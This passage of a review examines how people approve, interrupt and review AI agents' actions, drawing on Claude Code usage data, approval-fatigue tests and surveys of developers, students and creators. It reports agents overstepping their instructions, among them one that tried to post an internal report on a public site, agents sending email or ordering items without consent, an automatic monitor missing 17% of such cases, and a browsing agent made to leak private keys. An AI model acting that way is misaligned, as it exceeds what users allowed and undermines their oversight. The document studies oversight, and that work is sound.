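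Approvers also have to allow legitimate actions, since they could catch every unsafe one by refusing everything. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) uses a design that can measure both abilities. Each of its 80 volunteers used one of four interfaces to approve or deny 12 proposed actions, some unsafe and some legitimate. Two of the interfaces contain the same facts, but one lists them in chronological order and the other arranges them by the actions' combined effect. The difference matters when no single step looks wrong, as when an agent uploads a private video and later changes the account's default audience to public.

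*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares ways of deciding when an assistant should ask for approval, using 18 actions in one simulated day. Some participants are asked to approve every action, some rely on the assistant to ask when it is unsure, and some write rules in advance. The session lasts about 15 minutes, which, as in the other experiments, is too short to show whether people still read the requests after approving hundreds of them.

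None of these experiments had people approve a finished image, recording or video before an agent published it, and none compared checking the specification, approving single actions and approving the result before publication on the same task. The 39% detection rate for hidden programming errors may be too low for a mispronounced name, which anyone who knows the founder would hear, and too high for a false credit line.

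The museum could roughly measure how often its press officer catches errors. A colleague could put one known error into each of 20 practice videos, mix them with error-free ones, and count how many of the errors she catches. If she caught 12, her true rate for errors of that kind would probably be between about 40% and 80%. If she knew about the test, she would look harder than usual, so even this range might be optimistic.

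## Records of how people supervise agents in use

Companies that run agents can log what their users approve, reject and interrupt. These records can show what people do after they have approved hundreds of requests, which short experiments can't. But a log rarely shows whether someone was right to approve a request, whereas researchers who run an experiment know which results are wrong.

### New and experienced users

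The largest study is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It covers sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls (single actions such as running a command) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the material, so they used Claude to classify it.

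At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default before each file write and each shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Users could also turn on full auto-approval, which let it run without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

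Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that they watch closely. Users who turn on auto-approval have to interrupt a bad action they could previously have refused, so some interruptions just replace refusals. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

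Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context in 32% of cases. They interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, they do so to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns.

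The increase in auto-approval may partly reflect who keeps using the product. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start.

### How often the agent asks

According to Anthropic, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval before an action. Most of its questions were therefore about what the user wanted or information it lacked.

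*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in an independent collection of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Different definitions may explain some of the disagreement. *SWE-chat* appears to count only questions that the agent asks through a dedicated tool, which would miss a question at the end of an ordinary message.

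Users objected far more often after a turn had ended. In about 46% of their prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. This figure is approximate because a language model labeled the prompts, and it agreed with human annotators on whether a prompt was an objection only 79% of the time. Still, these developers evidently supervised mostly by looking at results.

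### What the approval rates count

Users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%, and adds that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Neither post gives a sample size or period for these rates. The February study doesn't report how often users approve requests.

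The 93% and 97% approval rates cover only requests that reached a person. File reads and searches don't need approval. By June, about half of the people using Claude Code in a terminal had also written rules that allowed certain shell commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off. The rates therefore leave out many actions that users chose in advance not to examine.

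This also makes the rise from 93% to 97% hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad proposals. The mix of users could also have changed. Auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automatic check, became available in March and may have attracted people who disliked prompts.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 97% approved | Single requests shown to a user | Actions allowed by a rule or with prompts off |
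| 39% rejected | Plans shown for approval | Why the user rejected the plan |
| 20% to over 40% | Sessions with full auto-approval | Whether the user was watching |
| 5% to 9% | Turns that users interrupted | Objections after the turn ended |

The rejection rates of 39% for plans and 3% for single commands do not show that people examine plans 13 times as carefully. A user can reject a safe plan because she wants something else, while a command to create a folder gives her little to disagree with. Users also see plans less often. Baumann and colleagues logged about 3,000 completed plans among 2 million tool calls.

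The way agents present actions for approval may matter too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that approval prompts for single commands usually show only the raw command, while plans and file changes come with the most information.

Still, people clearly do reject plans. In SWE-chat, presenting a finished plan made up 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. If Claude Code logs a rejected plan as an interruption, these interruptions may reflect the same behaviour as the 39%, though the two figures come from separate records.

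### Have people stopped looking?

A 97% approval rate could mean that users click without reading, or that nearly all the requests are harmless, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Suppose 2% of requests deserve rejection. A careful user who rejects all of these, and 1% of the harmless ones because she has changed her mind, approves about 97%. So does a careless user who catches only one bad request in ten but rejects 3% of the harmless ones because they look slow or unnecessary.

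Some evidence suggests that agents need less correction than they used to. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The February study describes the gradual increase in auto-approval as growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working.

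Measuring reading time would help separate these explanations. Someone who approves a 40-line script after one second hasn't read it. Timing has to start when the user opens the request, or it will include the time the request spent waiting. Comparing rejection rates for risky and routine requests would also help, as would counting how often users later undo something they approved.

The most direct test of whether people keep checking an agent's requests is to insert some known to be bad. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who rejected a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This strongly suggests that many people stop checking requests, although the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most manual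 prompts with its own automatic check.

Records from real projects suggest the same pattern but are less conclusive. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had submitted to open-source projects. These reviewers judged finished changes and could approve them, request changes or just comment, so their task was closer to approving a publication than to answering a permission prompt. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

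In the same projects, approval of changes written by humans fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers inspected less after many good experiences. But the study didn't measure code quality, and all four main agents received updates during 2025. Better code would earn more approvals and need fewer comments, so the fall in comments doesn't rule out a reasonable increase in trust.

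The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think this was probably because changes waited longer in a queue, not because reviewers read them more carefully.

### Requests per hour

According to the August post, developers make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic reports elsewhere that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, or four hours a day over a five-day week. At 200 requests a day, a user would get roughly one every 72 seconds, which helps explain approval fatigue.

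The SWE-chat records suggest that 200 approval requests is realistic for a heavy user. Sessions average about 111 tool calls, of which some 62% are shell commands or file changes. If each of these needed approval, an average session would produce about 69 requests, and three sessions just over 200. This is an upper estimate, because some shell commands only read files and a few very long sessions may raise the average.

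Reading the 200 requests for 15 seconds each would take 50 minutes a day, compared with less than seven minutes to click through them at two seconds each.

Careful reading also has little benefit on most days. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls from customers' agents, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same proportion applied here, one or two of the 200 requests would be irreversible, and the user would spend most of those 50 minutes reading requests whose effects she could undo.

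Many people switch off the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files; some reports involved both. Adding more prompts of this kind would probably make people switch them off sooner.

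### Fewer and larger decisions

One proposed remedy is to ask people about whole plans and a few serious actions instead of every command. If the user in the example spent three minutes on each of three plans and one minute on each of two irreversible actions, she would need 11 minutes a day instead of 50 and could give each decision much more attention.

The 39% rejection rate makes plan approval promising, but plans were fairly rare in that setting. If an agent presented one every few minutes, users might start approving them without reading. Larger decisions also give users more to overlook, and most participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* trusted a currency plan that couldn't work. Approving a plan also doesn't settle who checks the actions it doesn't mention.

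Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code uses a separate model to check actions that might do damage. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the March tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of the cases in which an agent had really overstepped its instructions, though there were only 52 such cases. Anthropic advised against using auto mode in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

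The August post also compares real sessions from May and June that a safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions were flagged. For example, if the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the rate there would look lower even if auto mode prevented no harm.

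Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. Later approval rates will therefore cover a different and probably smaller set of requests, so they will be hard to compare with the 97%.

### How much applies to media work

These records come mostly from programming, which also accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's wider sample. Programmers can run tests, compare versions line by line and restore an earlier one. Anthropic warns that people may be slower to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

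The museum's press officer can reasonably let the agent edit on its own and step in when something looks wrong, because she can restore an earlier cut. This is a poor way to supervise publication, since viewers may copy the video before she steps in.

She may also have less approval fatigue than a programmer. The video plans described by Zhang and colleagues averaged roughly eight to eleven tool calls, so approving every call would be tolerable for a single video. The batch of 40 clips would produce about 400 approval requests, which makes the programmers' experience much more relevant.

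The work in SWE-chat closest to media production is user interface design. About 74% of the prompts in that group were objections, compared with 46% overall. Agents may be worse at visual work, or its faults may be easier to see. If the museum's experience were similar, the press officer would send back many drafts, and "looks good" would be the exception.

In one example close to publishing, a team at Adobe uses Claude Code in auto mode to build and check pricing and promotional web pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers receive the finished changes for review. This puts the human decision just before release, but the August post doesn't include the number of changes the engineers reject. The post also describes an incident inside Anthropic in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to put it on a public site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt.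 A media agent could easily make the same switch with an unfinished video.

Nobody appears to have published comparable approval records for agents that make images or video or publish the results. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 sessions, including part of SWE-chat, but all of them are coding sessions. *JarvisHub* (2026) describes a system that records how creative agents work, including the feedback they receive, but reports only demonstrations. Adobe Express' *How creators use AI video tools across platforms* (2026) surveyed 384 people in the US who make videos and found that 71% had used AI video tools, but this figure doesn't show how they check the results. Fan and colleagues want comparisons of video systems to include rejected candidates and the cost of checking as well as the final video, which would at least show how much work gets discarded.

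Media companies could collect better evidence of reviewers' attention than coding companies have. It's hard to know how long a programmer needs to read a command, but a 60-second video takes 60 seconds to watch at normal speed. If a system logged playback and a press officer approved the video after playing only ten seconds of it, the log would show that she hadn't watched the rest.

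## What users and developers say they want to review

Usage records show what people approved, but not which decisions they would have liked to make themselves. Researchers have to ask people about that, and the answers differ among agent users, developers and newsroom staff.

### Students whose agent sent an email

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, the software that also ran MJ Rathbun. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent as capable as this one. The documents were invented, and the email went to a test account. After each task, the students rated the experience from 1 to 5:

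| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted to be asked first | Wanted to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Find the right file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

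The same students would mostly let the agent search their files without asking but wanted it to stop before it sent an email. The 2.85 for the file search is close to the middle of the scale, so they weren't strongly opposed to being asked there.

All 20 complained that the agent had sent the email without checking with them, even though sending it was part of the task, and 18 wanted a preview. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. A press officer who types "make a video and post it" may expect the same, so an agent shouldn't treat the word "post" in a request as approval to publish.

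Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The user understands what the agent did and thinks it did the job reasonably well, but regrets that it acted without her explicit consent. A better model could prevent disappointment with bad results, but it wouldn't prevent delegation regret, because the user objects to having had no chance to say no. Delegation regret also differs from automation surprise, a term from aircraft cockpit research for an operator's confusion about what an automated system is doing.

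The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the discomfort may have come from its text. All the students did the tasks in the same order. They were partly reacting to the design of this version of OpenClaw, which sends emails without showing them to the user first.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than when the stakes are high. Their evidence is that the students were happy to delegate the last task, which the researchers rated as having the highest stakes. But the agent only identified the file and didn't submit it, so the students could still check its choice. If the agent had handed in the assignment, they might have wanted to approve it first as much as they did the email. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways and propose varying visibility and reversibility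 separately.

For smaller surprises, telling the user seems to be enough. When the agent planned the schedule, it also saved a file that nobody had requested, and eight students said this surprised them. One complained that the agent hadn't mentioned the file. A museum's agent could similarly list the drafts it has saved instead of asking permission to save each one.

### Harms and precautions in web browsing

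*Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines problems that people encountered outside the laboratory. The researchers went through 1,850 Reddit posts, kept 221 about agents' unintended consequences, and interviewed 14 other people who had used such agents. Their search terms included "mistake" and "fault", so the posts show what can go wrong but not how often.

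Some of the harms were expensive or irreversible. One agent ordered two items without telling the user. Another chose flights on the 18th and 27th when the user had asked for the 19th and 26th. An agent accidentally stopped a long screen recording, and the user lost all the footage. An agent gave one user made-up contact details. Another couldn't identify the intended recipient of a message because the profile name differed from the name the user had saved. A similar fault could lead the museum's agent to send a private draft to the wrong person.

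Several of the worst harms in the study were feared rather than experienced, such as an agent wiping a computer or staying logged in to an account after finishing its task. These fears are reasonable, since researchers got an unprotected version of Magentic-UI to leak private keys, but they don't show that such harm is common.

The users had developed their own precautions:

- **Supervision:** they watched the agent closely, took over in risky situations, or required confirmation for sensitive operations.
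- **Separation:** they ran the agent on a second device or a virtual machine, or restricted it to one folder.
- **Withholding:** they gave it blank data instead of personal details, or didn't use it for sensitive business documents at all.
- **Limits:** they capped its running time or the amount of computing it could use.

Separation and withholding work even when nobody is supervising the agent, although they can't help with a task that requires the sensitive material. The museum could keep unpublished photographs of living people out of the agent's folder, but the agent needs the pictures it is supposed to put in the video.

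The people who wanted control also disliked frequent interruptions. One software engineer wanted the agent to wait for a person before every sensitive operation and show the context clearly, but only at "critical junctures" and without constant questions. Others found that waiting for the agent and confirming its steps took so long that they might as well do the task themselves.

A login that required a QR code happened to stop one consultant's agent from publishing an item on the Chinese platform WeChat.

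### What developers do instead of asking

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed developers, who decide whether a product has an approval step. The 35 participants came from different product teams at IBM, most often in customer support, information technology and corporate services. All had built and deployed agents for users and had worked on the risks, so they were probably more aware of risk than most developers.

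Each developer chose one risk their team had tried to reduce and described its causes, its consequences and the controls they had used. Seven limited the agent's autonomy by having users confirm, approve or revise what it did, which they considered especially important for high-stakes operations. For example, one agent needed the user's approval before running a function that deleted a policy, and another let users change a customer-support plan they didn't like.

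Each developer discussed the controls for a single risk, so the share of these products with approval steps may be higher than seven out of 35. The count also leaves out some teams that added checks partway through long tasks, because Lee and colleagues classify those checks separately. One developer explained that without such checks, users would have to "wait for an hour before getting any feedback".

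Developers used many other controls, often several at once:

| Control | Developers who described it |
|---|---|
| Fixing some steps, responses or output formats in advance | 15 |
| Checking the agent's work automatically, often with another AI model | 14 |
| Showing users the agent's steps, explanations or sources | 13 |
| Filtering the data that goes in or out | 11 |
| Restricting access to data and combinations of tools | 9 |
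| Limiting which tools the agent has and how it uses them | 8 |

Most of these limits work without asking the user anything during a run. For instance, a video agent that can only save drafts can't publish by mistake, and nobody has to approve each save. But limits also make the agent less useful. One developer said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

Twenty-two developers said that reducing risk added engineering work, 12 described a trade-off with the agent's performance, nine had postponed safeguards because of time pressure, and six mentioned the expense of extra computation. These figures cover every kind of control, so they don't show that developers avoid approval steps specifically because of delay. Seventeen developers worried that their automatic controls were inconsistent, often because an AI model also ran the controls.

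The developers gave priority to risks that could harm the product, such as poor performance, lost users or unhappy clients. The photographer whose picture appears in the museum's video is neither a user nor a client, so his interests could easily come last. Legal duties might change this, since 11 developers considered the consequences of breaking regulations when they set priorities.

They also disagreed about who is responsible when something goes wrong. One developer saw the agent as a tool and said the office worker would be to blame if it worked badly. Another didn't want a company to fire an employee over an agent's mistake. An approval step can make this disagreement worse, because it records the user's consent even if she had no realistic way to spot the error.

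### Journalists, video makers and other creators

Nobody appears to have asked a large group of media workers directly whether an agent may publish for them. The largest survey on a related question is in Adobe's *87 Percent of Creators Say Creative AI Is Growing Their Business* (2026). The Harris Poll surveyed more than 16,000 people in eight countries who publish online several times a month and earn money from it, and 85% said the creator should always make the final creative decision, whether the AI is generative or agentic. Adobe's *91 Percent of Australian Creators Say Creative AI Is Growing Their Business* (2026) reports a share of 90% among the more than 2,000 creators in Australia.

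A "creative decision" isn't necessarily a decision to publish. A creator could choose the final cut and let an agent post it, or approve the post without having chosen the music. Adobe also asked what would make creators most comfortable giving an agent more independence. The most common answer, at 44%, was the ability to "review, edit, or undo at any point". This combines three things, and someone who chose it because of "undo" may not want to review anything in advance. Creators also wanted to know what the agent was doing and why (37%) and to have clear limits on its data and tools (34%).

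*Dream machine* (2026) reports that 70% of creators in Adobe's 2025 survey were optimistic about agentic AI, which the survey described as "tools that act on your behalf". That description doesn't mention publishing, so creators could be optimistic about agents and still want to review their work before it is published. More than half of creators (57%) said that AI output usually needs moderate or extensive editing before they can share it, which gives them a practical reason to review it first. Adobe sells creative AI tools and has an interest in presenting creators as keen but in need of well-designed controls.

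*The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) examined four Norwegian newsrooms during the 2025 election. All four required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication and to mark any exceptions clearly. Managers said they trusted journalists to check the material critically, but managers at two of the newspapers, Dagbladet and VG, also said their organisations needed to tolerate more errors caused by AI.

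In *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026), a study of local journalism, six participants worried about losing autonomy or being unable to verify what AI produces, and three stressed that AI must remain under human control. Approving the final output would give journalists control, but it wouldn't help them verify a claim whose source they can't find.

In smaller studies of video work, people reviewed scripts and scenes as well as the finished product. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) followed a university newsroom's TikTok team for 14 weeks. An AI tool turned web articles into short scripts and storyboards, and the five student creators had to change or discard flawed narratives, some of them socially inappropriate. The team published 16 videos, little more than one a week, so they had far more time for each than a press officer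 with a batch of 40 clips would.

### How the groups differ

| Group | Who was asked | What they wanted or used |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 people | Approval before sending an email |
| Users of browsing agents | 221 posts and 14 interviews | Confirmation of sensitive operations, without constant questions |
| Developers | 35 people at IBM | Mostly restrictions and automatic checks, with approval for some serious actions |
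| Online creators | More than 16,000 people | The final creative decision |
| Newsrooms | Four in Norway | Human approval before publication |

The students divided actions mainly by whether the result would reach somebody else. Developers also considered severity and reversibility, but weighed safeguards against delay, engineering work and the usefulness of the product. This difference comes partly from the questions, since the students rated single tasks and the developers discussed whole products. The two groups also face different consequences. A user whose agent sends an embarrassing message has to deal with the recipient, while a developer who adds a prompt has to build it and may lose customers who find it annoying.

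These priorities could let agents publish without review. A developer who requires approval only for deleting company data might let an agent post freely on social media, because a bad post doesn't damage the software. The museum's press officer would probably let the agent delete its own drafts but require it to ask before posting.

### Why people who want control may not check carefully

Saying you want the final decision takes no effort, but checking each video takes time. The students' ratings suggest that wanting to be asked first is separate from wanting to check the result. Their wish to be asked first was 1.80 points higher for the email than for the file search, but their wish to check the result was only 0.35 points higher, and differences between tasks in the wish to check weren't statistically significant. The gap may be exaggerated, because checking an email that has already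 been sent is of little use.

A person can also feel in control without having examined much. In *A Text-Native Interface for Generative Video Authoring* (2026), six participants left nearly the whole process to the AI agents in a video tool called Doki. Participants often compared themselves to film directors, and they could delegate most of the production and still feel a strong sense of authorship. That feeling may be justified when someone has chosen the story and the style, but it doesn't mean that a date in the narration is right.

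Actual behaviour fits this explanation. Most participants in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues preferred extra checks, but the published results don't show that they missed fewer errors. Anthropic's paid testers let most of the clearly dangerous commands through.

The problem also affects people with a professional duty to check. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* draws on interviews with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. Almost every newsroom regarded human oversight as its main safeguard, but already overstretched editors had to do much of the extra checking. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI policy at Czech Television, pointed out how easy it is not to open the sources an AI tool cites.

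The same article describes a 2026 working paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave on "cognitive surrender", the tendency to leave judgement and effort to an AI system. In three studies with 1,372 participants, people adopted AI answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and still became more confident. A press officer could likewise want the final say and then approve whatever the agent proposes.

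No study here measured both how much control people want and how well they review. Researchers could do this by giving many reviewers the practice-video test suggested for the museum and asking how much control they want. Until then, a survey in which 85% of creators want the final decision can support giving them an approval button, but it isn't evidence of how well they will spot problems before approving.

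Scroll, an Indian news site, found that closely checking AI-assisted work was tiring its staff, and the Reuters Institute reports that the site now limits how much of this work they are expected to review. The museum could do the same. At the earlier estimate of 46 minutes for 40 clips, a half-hour daily limit would let the press officer check about 26 clips, leaving the other 14 for the next day.
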